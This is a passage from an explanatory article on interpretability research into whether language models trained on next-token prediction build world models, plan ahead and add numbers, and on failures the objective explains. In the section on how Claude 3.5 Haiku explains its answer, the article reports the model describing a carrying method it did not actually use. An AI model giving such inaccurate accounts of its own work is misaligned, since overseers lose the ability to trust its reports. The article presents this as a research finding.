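|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 0.00 | 5% |
| Taxi, random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
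| Taxi, shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 8% |

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

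Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

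This experiment tests whether a network draws on the true state of the world when it learns a new task. A network could represent the state and still fail the test if the further training relied on something else in its activations. Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on networks trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, the networks often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were often recovering "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. They also cite a 2024 investigation that described Othello-GPT as using a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. But such rules could together still produce an accurate board.

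Learning to predict moves did help with new tasks. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, the pre-trained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So it had learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't generalise the way a network that always used the full board would.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the orbit result. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing in the input to indicate which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It had to learn this from the data and only partly succeeded. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token representations with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Without an accurate representation of positions, a network can't work out distances or forces.

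They then trained networks on a simpler set of orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and scoring predictions by their distance from the true position. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. Two recent positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they show where the planet is and how it is moving. Probes could read the force almost perfectly from a network given only two positions ($R^2$ of 0.999). Probes of a network given 100 positions read the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998).

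The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So here better prediction went with Kepler's description rather than Newton's. An ellipse describes an orbit accurately, and it would be odd to call a network that uses one a mere guesser. But an ellipse doesn't help with questions about forces in other situations, and Liu and colleagues argue that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. Their evidence for the two descriptions comes from probes, not interventions. Their task was also easier than the original, because the central mass was the same in every orbit.

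### Adding another training objective

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so the next-token loss doesn't force it to gather the important information into one compact summary. Belief states like the ones Shai and colleagues found are therefore not guaranteed to form. To train for a good internal picture more directly, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues add a second objective.

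Next-Latent Prediction trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network receives the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and predicts the final activations at the next position. The transformer's loss includes the errors in these predictions, so training favours activations that can be updated from one position to the next without using the earlier text.

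Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token predictions and these updates are perfect, the activations must form a belief state. They argue that one could start at any position, read off the probabilities for the next token, choose a token, update the activations, and repeat until the end of the sequence. The activations at the starting position must therefore already contain everything in the past that helps predict the future.

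Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random walks through Manhattan. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression, and one with the extra objective scored 0.71. When they replaced 75% of the turns, 85% of the ordinary transformer's routes were valid, compared with 95% for the other. In the original taxi study, the corresponding network scored 0.50 for compression, and 74% of its routes were valid. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so longer training may account for a large part of the improvement over that study. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead, the kind of extra objective that DeepSeek used for its V4 models, also produced 95% valid routes when turns were replaced, but its compression score was no better than the ordinary transformer's.

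The extra objective made a bigger difference on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines several numbers to reach a target. The ordinary transformer solved 33% of the puzzles, and the versions with Next-Latent Prediction solved 55% to 59%. The effect on ordinary language was much smaller. In models with 1.3 billion weights, the average score on a set of language tests rose from 58.8% to at most 59.2%, and next-token prediction got slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models might benefit more, but they didn't test this.

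### Why some networks find the structure and others don't

One reason is that a wrong internal picture raises the loss much more in some tasks than in others. Suppose an Othello position has ten equally likely legal moves, and a mistake about one disc makes the network give one of them a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%. If it spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, its average loss at that position rises by about 0.37, so training pushes it strongly to get the disc right. By contrast, a taxi network that gives 1% of its probability to a street that doesn't exist adds only about 0.01 to its loss. The orbit data never includes the force, so ignoring it doesn't raise a network's loss if the network can predict the positions another way.

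The variety of the data also matters. A network trained only on shortest routes gets little information about what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks go almost everywhere. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference by itself. The network trained on routes with varied street lengths had about 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on true shortest routes, but its compression score was no better (0.05 compared with 0.10). It's harder to separate the effects of variety and amount for Othello, because the random games were both more varied than the championship games and far more numerous (about 20 million compared with 112,000).

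The tests also differ in how strict they are. The random-walk taxi network gets a perfect compression score if the test covers only the next turn, but 0.50 if it covers full continuations. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch failed the pair. They also counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. So a score of 0.50 doesn't mean half of the network's map was wrong.

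Researchers also disagree about what a world model is. Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT clearly has such a representation, and the interventions show that the network uses it. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues required a network to allow exactly the sequences that are possible in the real world. Othello-GPT comes close to this if trained on random games, but not if trained on championship games. The orbit study's criterion is harder still to meet, because the network must also rely on the true state when it learns new tasks. Liu and colleagues require a world model to capture the laws that produce the data, which a network that fits ellipses doesn't do.

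The Othello interventions are strong evidence that next-token training can teach a network more than which tokens tend to follow which, contrary to the premise of the guessing claim. The modular addition results show that a network can move from memorised answers to a general method, although weight decay helped. The taxi and orbit results don't contradict these findings, but they show that a network can predict well without having an accurate picture of the world.

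### What carries over to large models?

None of this shows how often large language models learn such structure. Othello-GPT was trained only on 20 million games, all with the same few rules. A large model trains on text about an enormous number of subjects, many of which get much less coverage. That text is also full of errors and disagreements, whereas every random Othello game followed the rules. But ordinary text often describes the same thing in many ways, which might help as random walks did.

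Checking what a large model has learned is also harder. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more mechanisms to solve harder problems. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that the same pattern appears in large models, citing evidence that Llama 2 represents places and dates in a form that linear probes can read. This evidence is encouraging, but we would need interventions like the ones on Othello-GPT to establish that the model uses this information.

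The experiments also do little to weaken Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because reconstructing a board from a list of moves doesn't connect words to anything outside language. But the reconstruction is evidence against the parrot paper's broader claim that a language model's output isn't based on any model of the world, at least if a game counts as a world.

A few studies have tested large models directly. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were complete. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements for both only 21% of the time. In the orbit study, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked them to fill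 in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to work out what they were predicting. All of these models are now old. They had also received post-training, so their mistakes can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

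## What happens inside a large model as it writes the next word?

Several groups have intervened on large language models much as researchers did on Othello-GPT. This is harder, partly because researchers often don't know what to look for. They could guess that an Othello network might represent the board, but it is less obvious what a model trained on text from across the web might represent when it adds two numbers or writes a poem.

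### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so studying neurons one at a time isn't very informative. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model", which approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Texas.

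For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or add features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas wouldn't have responded this way. But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a two-step inference and a shortcut both contributed to the answer.

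These methods have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model leaves gaps that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each position draws information from, so the graphs can't show how those patterns arose. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

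The examples can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The interventions are the most important evidence, because they test the original model and not just its approximate copy. Haiku has also had post-training, which may account for some of the findings.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths leading to the answer. One works with rough sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works only with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

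The two paths give the answer only when combined. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

Schools teach a different method, in which a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1. The paths the researchers found in Haiku don't include a separate step for carrying. The rough path accounts for the carried 1 by putting the sum near 92 instead of near 82.

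Anthropic's researchers tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36. The model then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, it answered 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would be 2. The results support the claim that the two paths are separate, but they don't fit the account exactly.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of start and end times for astronomical observations. The earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Each volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for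 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that the model was adding. If it had memorised the reference, replacing the feature for one sum with the feature for another shouldn't have produced a different year whose last digit matched the new sum. It also shows how useful addition is for predicting text, since a network that learned it would lower its loss on tables, timetables and bibliographies as well as on school exercises.

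### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the method it had described.

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition from its training text, where people usually describe carrying. But people don't write down the rough sizes and last digits that Haiku uses, so it had to develop that method without a description to copy.

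This example partly supports both sides of the dispute about guessing. The model worked out "95" from the two numbers. Its explanation is much closer to what the critics describe, because it resembles what people write in that situation and has little connection to the process it is supposed to explain. So a model can have good grounds for an answer but not for the next sentence of the same conversation. We also can't reliably find out how a model does something by asking it.

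### Is a collection of rules of thumb a calculation?

Other models besides Haiku also add in this piecemeal way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. These models were pre-trained and had no further training on arithmetic, so the results are better evidence about next-token prediction than the results for Haiku.

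One of their examples is 226 − 68. In Llama 3, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the numbers in the problem falling within a certain range. No single neuron identifies the answer, but 158 fits more of the patterns than any other number does, so it gets the highest score. The model needs only about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers to do this.

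The researchers defined several types of rule and could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one of them. They counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it most had at least a 60% overlap with those the rule predicted, so many neurons may follow their rule only loosely. These rules already explained most of the models' correct answers early in training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. By contrast, the small networks that learned to add on a clock used a single trigonometric formula for every pair of numbers.

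Whether this counts as calculation depends on what we expect a calculation to be. A student taking a multiple-choice test might have to choose between 85, 93, 95 and 115 as the answer to 36 + 59. The student could estimate that the sum is a bit over 90, notice that it must end in 5, and choose 95. Most of us would say the student had worked out the answer using a shortcut. The answer depends on the relevant properties of the two numbers and would change if the numbers did. Similarly, a model that combines many such rules has grounds for its answer.

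But rules about ranges and last digits work only for the kinds of numbers that training has fitted them to, whereas the school method of carrying works for numbers of any length. So there is reason to doubt a model's mental arithmetic on unusually long numbers, even if it does well on short ones.

Researchers still disagree about whether large models carry digits when they do arithmetic. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) argues that they do something similar, but with a continuous quantity that they round imperfectly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry if the problems are suitably formatted. It suggests that large models may lack one because their training data never required systematic carrying.

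Probes have also detected information about the carry in large models, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had shown that the models use it. Because carrying is essential to addition, the paper also questions whether the addition mechanisms found so far actually produce the answers. There may be more than one mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model could contain both rules of thumb and exact computation.

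### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts one token at a time can plan ahead. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected it to write most of the line without considering the rhyme, then choose a last word that rhymed and made sense.

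Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model usually ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, dropping "like a starving", which fits "rabbit" but not "habit".

The researchers could also add a plan of their own. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They tried this with "green" and "rabbit" in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "hare", which suggests that the feature stands for the animal and not just for a spelling.

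"Planning" here means only that an internal representation of a later word influences the words that come before it. The couplet is a clear case, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the other poems or their method failed to detect the planning.

Next-token training can reward this kind of planning, even though it scores each token separately. People who write couplets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a network that has computed how a line will probably end can better predict the words in the middle, which lowers its loss.

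### Do other models plan too?

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Several groups have instead studied open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions seem to conflict.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, including both base models and models with post-training. They used a much simpler method than Anthropic's. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each word and calculated

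$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They then added $s$ to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line, a technique called steering, and let the model write the second line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, "every trick" became "sun and rain".

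Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the missing word. There was no longer a line to rhyme with, but all the models still produced words from the original rhyme group more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, although it is weaker in small ones.

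In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a narrower conclusion from 14 models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better there than at the first word of the next line. On their own, these results might suggest that all three models, like Haiku, had a plan ready at the line break.

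The interventions didn't support this. Ma and Rui ran a model on two versions of a line, ending for example in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". Copying the activations in every layer switched the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but only 0% to 7% of the time in the other 13 models. When they copied the activations at the last word instead, even the largest Qwen and Llama models switched rhymes about three-quarters of the time. So these models got the rhyme from the word itself, even though a probe could also read it at the line break.

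In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced the difference to five attention heads, the units within a layer that perform attention. About halfway through the network, these heads copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to matter much.

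*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the strictest definition of planning. Under this definition, a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits the word. Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos takes no planning.

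Researchers tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs information about the noun that comes next. The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Removing those features made "an" less likely.

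The same models did little planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme, but the words leading up to it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly started the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then retrieved the first line's sound near the end and used it to choose a word. This is roughly what Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku. Occasionally, the largest model prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

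| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Result in couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for planned words at the line break | Changed the last word and the words before it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Average activations at the last word or the line break | Changed the rhyme in all models at the last word, but clearly in only a few at the line break |
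| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Complete activations at the last word or the line break | Changed the rhyme at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Changed the rhyme in larger models, with little sign of preparation |

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of planning. Changing the activations at the word "brick" is a lot like changing the word. A model that didn't use "brick" to find a rhyme until the end of the second line would also respond to that change. So changing the activations there shows where a model gets the rhyme, but not when it starts to use it.

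The two studies mostly agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, though Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering, they got the same pattern as before. So the studies disagree about whether all models plan or only one does mainly because they define planning differently, not because they use different methods. Both found that Gemma3 27B handles rhymes differently from Qwen and Llama models, but neither explains why. Size can't be the whole reason, because the Llama model with 70 billion weights doesn't use the information at the line break.

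The studies conflict on whether the words in the middle of the line prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found signs of this in every model they tested, including Qwen models, while Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any in theirs. The difference may arise because Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word. With that help, the model might have rhymed after almost any beginning, so a slight benefit from preparation could have gone unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed all such help, which makes their test more sensitive.

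A more sensitive test might also detect something other than planning. Many words that rhyme with "light" have related meanings, such as "night" and "bright". A line about stars is more likely than most to end in one of them, even if the model didn't choose the subject for the rhyme. Steering with an average of such words could have a similar effect.

On current evidence, looking a short way ahead, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow, seems fairly common, while planning a whole line in advance seems to depend on the model. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models too, so post-training isn't necessary for it, although post-trained models usually showed stronger effects. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss. They add that pre-training may do little to encourage planning, because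 the training text supplies the "an" before "accountant" even if the model fails to predict it.

All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 70 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's larger V4 model.

### Predicting a line break

A poem is an unusual test, and planning goes beyond what most people mean by predicting the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies the much more ordinary task of predicting line breaks. Emails, computer code and old documents often have a fixed maximum line width, so to predict them well, a model has to predict when the next token will be a line break.

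A language model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it can't see that a line is running out of space as a person can. Nothing indicates how many characters each token contains or where the margin is. The researchers used a text with lines of up to 50 characters, and the current line already had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight were left, so the correct prediction was a line break. Knowing which words usually follow the previous one doesn't help much in predicting that break, because the same words could appear anywhere on a line.

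Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks well in fixed-width text once it has processed a few lines. Gurnee and colleagues found that it estimates the number of characters in the current line and compares this with the width of earlier lines to determine how much space remains. It then compares that space with the length of the predicted next word.

Several attention heads in the first layers make rough estimates of the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming an average of about four characters per token. They then correct these estimates for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of the heads' outputs is a much better estimate than any one head could give.

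The model stores each count as a point on a twisting curve, which takes up only six of its many dimensions, rather than as a single number that gets larger along the line. Probes alone could have been misleading about this, because a linear probe could predict the count very accurately ($R^2$ of 0.985), which might suggest that the model represents it along a straight line. Unlike a straight line, the curve can keep 150 different counts far enough apart to distinguish without needing enormous activations for the largest ones.

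It also makes the comparison with the line width easy. A simplified version uses a circle, with the count $c$ at angle $\theta c$ and the width $w$ at angle $\theta w$. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount $\theta\epsilon$ and measure how closely the two then match:

$$\cos\theta(w - c - \epsilon)$$

The match is best when $w - c = \epsilon$, meaning exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. With $\epsilon = 8$, the head would respond most strongly at the 42nd character of a 50-character line and the 72nd of an 80-character line. The same rotation works for any width. Haiku uses several heads with different values of $\epsilon$, because a single head's response doesn't always distinguish between different numbers of remaining characters. One head, for example, responds much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17.

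Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the expected word in directions that are nearly at right angles. If we plot one on each axis, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers confirmed that the model uses these representations by altering them. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the representation of 42 characters with that of another number, the model predicted a line break or a word according to the new count.

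The researchers also used what they had learned to construct an illusion. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the length of the line, some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. It had applied a rule from code that doesn't apply to prose. Most of the other 179 pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

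Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, and Haiku does it by measuring the line. This doesn't show the model understands the text. The account is also incomplete. For example, Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths.

Other researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break task and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it does the task. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same curves in four other tasks, including tracking indentation and how deeply brackets are nested. They found the curves when a model could get the quantity from nearby tokens. When it had to combine information from different parts of the text, the representations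 were more complicated or had no clear shape.

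## Which failures does next-token training explain?

Two "@" signs in ordinary prose made Haiku misjudge a line break because the model applied a pattern that suits records of computer code. Its training text explains that mistake quite well, and critics who call language models guessers can point to more serious ones. The evidence that next-token training causes a failure is strongest when someone predicted the failure from the training objective before looking for it, or changed the objective and saw the failure shrink.

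### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, so a biologist would expect them to remember places well. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend on buried seeds much less. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They start from the problem that training posed, predicting the next word of internet text, and work out which tasks a system shaped by that problem should find hard. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.)

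One of their tasks is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding has a single right answer, and a program that moves each letter back will find it whether or not the message makes sense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would nevertheless do worse when the message was an unlikely piece of text. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

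$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{cipher}) \;\propto\; P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{message})\;P(\text{message})$$

If a model could decode perfectly, only one message would fit the cipher, and the last factor wouldn't matter. But suppose it is slightly unsure about one word, and the letters favour "jungle" over "bridge" by nine to one. If "bridge" is 20 times as common in such sentences, the products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 20, so "jungle" ends up with a probability of only 31%. (The researchers don't claim that a network carries out this calculation, only that its errors should look as if it did.)

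They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher common on the web because people use it to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site. It decoded only 13% of sentences with odd words in scrambled order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" It correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it wasn't. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling didn't cause these errors.

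The rarity of the task mattered too. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

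That answer illustrates what critics mean by guessing, because it is fluent but has hardly any connection to the letters. The results for the familiar cipher fit the guessing claim less well. Picking likely text could not get 13% of the scrambled sentences exactly right, because those sentences are so unlikely. Even some of the mistakes show signs of decoding. When the correct answer was "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users", and both wrong words have as many letters as the right ones. GPT-4 was apparently decoding imperfectly and falling back on likely text where it was unsure.

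The objective is only part of the explanation. Neural networks generally do better on tasks they have had more practice with, so language models' trouble with rare ciphers comes at least as much from what people post on the web as from next-token prediction. The pull towards likely sentences is more closely connected to the objective. McCoy and colleagues predict only which tasks will be harder than others, and don't say that any are impossible.

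In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the right answer was likely text. Both sets of results are now old, so the percentages may not describe models from late 2026.

### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can normally also say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't. Barrington and her work are fictional. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that the facts wouldn't overlap with anything in the pre-training text. They then trained models further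 on sentences that always put the name first for some of these people and the description first for others. After training on "A is B", a model given "B is" assigned "A" no higher a probability than a random alternative.

The training objective makes this easy to understand. For the sentence about Barrington, the loss includes a term for each word of the description, given her name. It also includes a term for her name, but that term scores the probability of "Daphne" at the start of a sentence, before the description has appeared. No term involves the probability of the name given the description, so training on the sentence doesn't directly raise that probability. A network could still connect the two if it stored facts in a form that worked in both directions, but the loss doesn't reward this unless the text also contains the fact in the other order.

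Well-known facts do appear in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up constantly and most very rarely. A fact stated only once on the web appears in only one order.

Changing the training reduces the failure. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned by ordinary next-token prediction, with GLM, which learned by filling in blanks. When questions reversed the order of the training sentences,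 GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove much. But a modified form of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 points, which is good evidence that the objective was partly responsible.

The failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. Berglund and colleagues also found that a model can usually answer in either direction if the sentence about Barrington is in the text it is processing. These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier.

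The reversal curse supports the critics in one respect, because what those models had learned about Barrington worked more like a one-way association between phrases than like knowledge about a person. But a model may still have grounds for its answer in the direction it did learn. We don't conclude that people are guessing the letters of the alphabet just because most of them find it much harder to recite backwards.

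### A puzzle that is easy backwards

Another common criticism is that errors must pile up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or more than 86%. This calculation assumes that only one sequence of tokens is correct and that a model never recovers from a slip. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the arithmetic but argue that it describes a fault in how the model produces output. A model with this problem still predicts each next token well, so a program that checked the model's output and backtracked after mistakes might get a correct answer from it. They wanted to know whether training itself can produce a bad predictor.

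Their test is a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point and exactly one reaches the goal. In a small version, the two paths might be 12, 67, 90, 22 and 12, 45, 8, 31. The network receives the links in random order: 90→22, 12→45, 8→31, 67→90, 12→67, 45→8. It then receives the start, 12, and the goal, 22, and must write "12, 67, 90, 22". The only difficult part is choosing between 67 and 45. Working backwards from the goal makes that easy, because the only link into 22 comes from 90, and the only link into 90 comes from 67.

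But during next-token training, the network always gets the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict 90, it already has 67, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 67. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The shortcut works for every step after the first.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, the later steps produce little error signal, and only the first step still requires finding the path. That is very hard to learn from a single token, because the network has to chain together several steps back from the goal, and getting only some of them right doesn't lower the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search.

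Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-2, and a different type of network called Mamba on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The networks fit the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they found the right path about half the time when there were two paths and a fifth of the time when there were five, as if picking at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

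Next-token training therefore caused these networks to answer the first step without grounds, even though the puzzle contained everything they needed.

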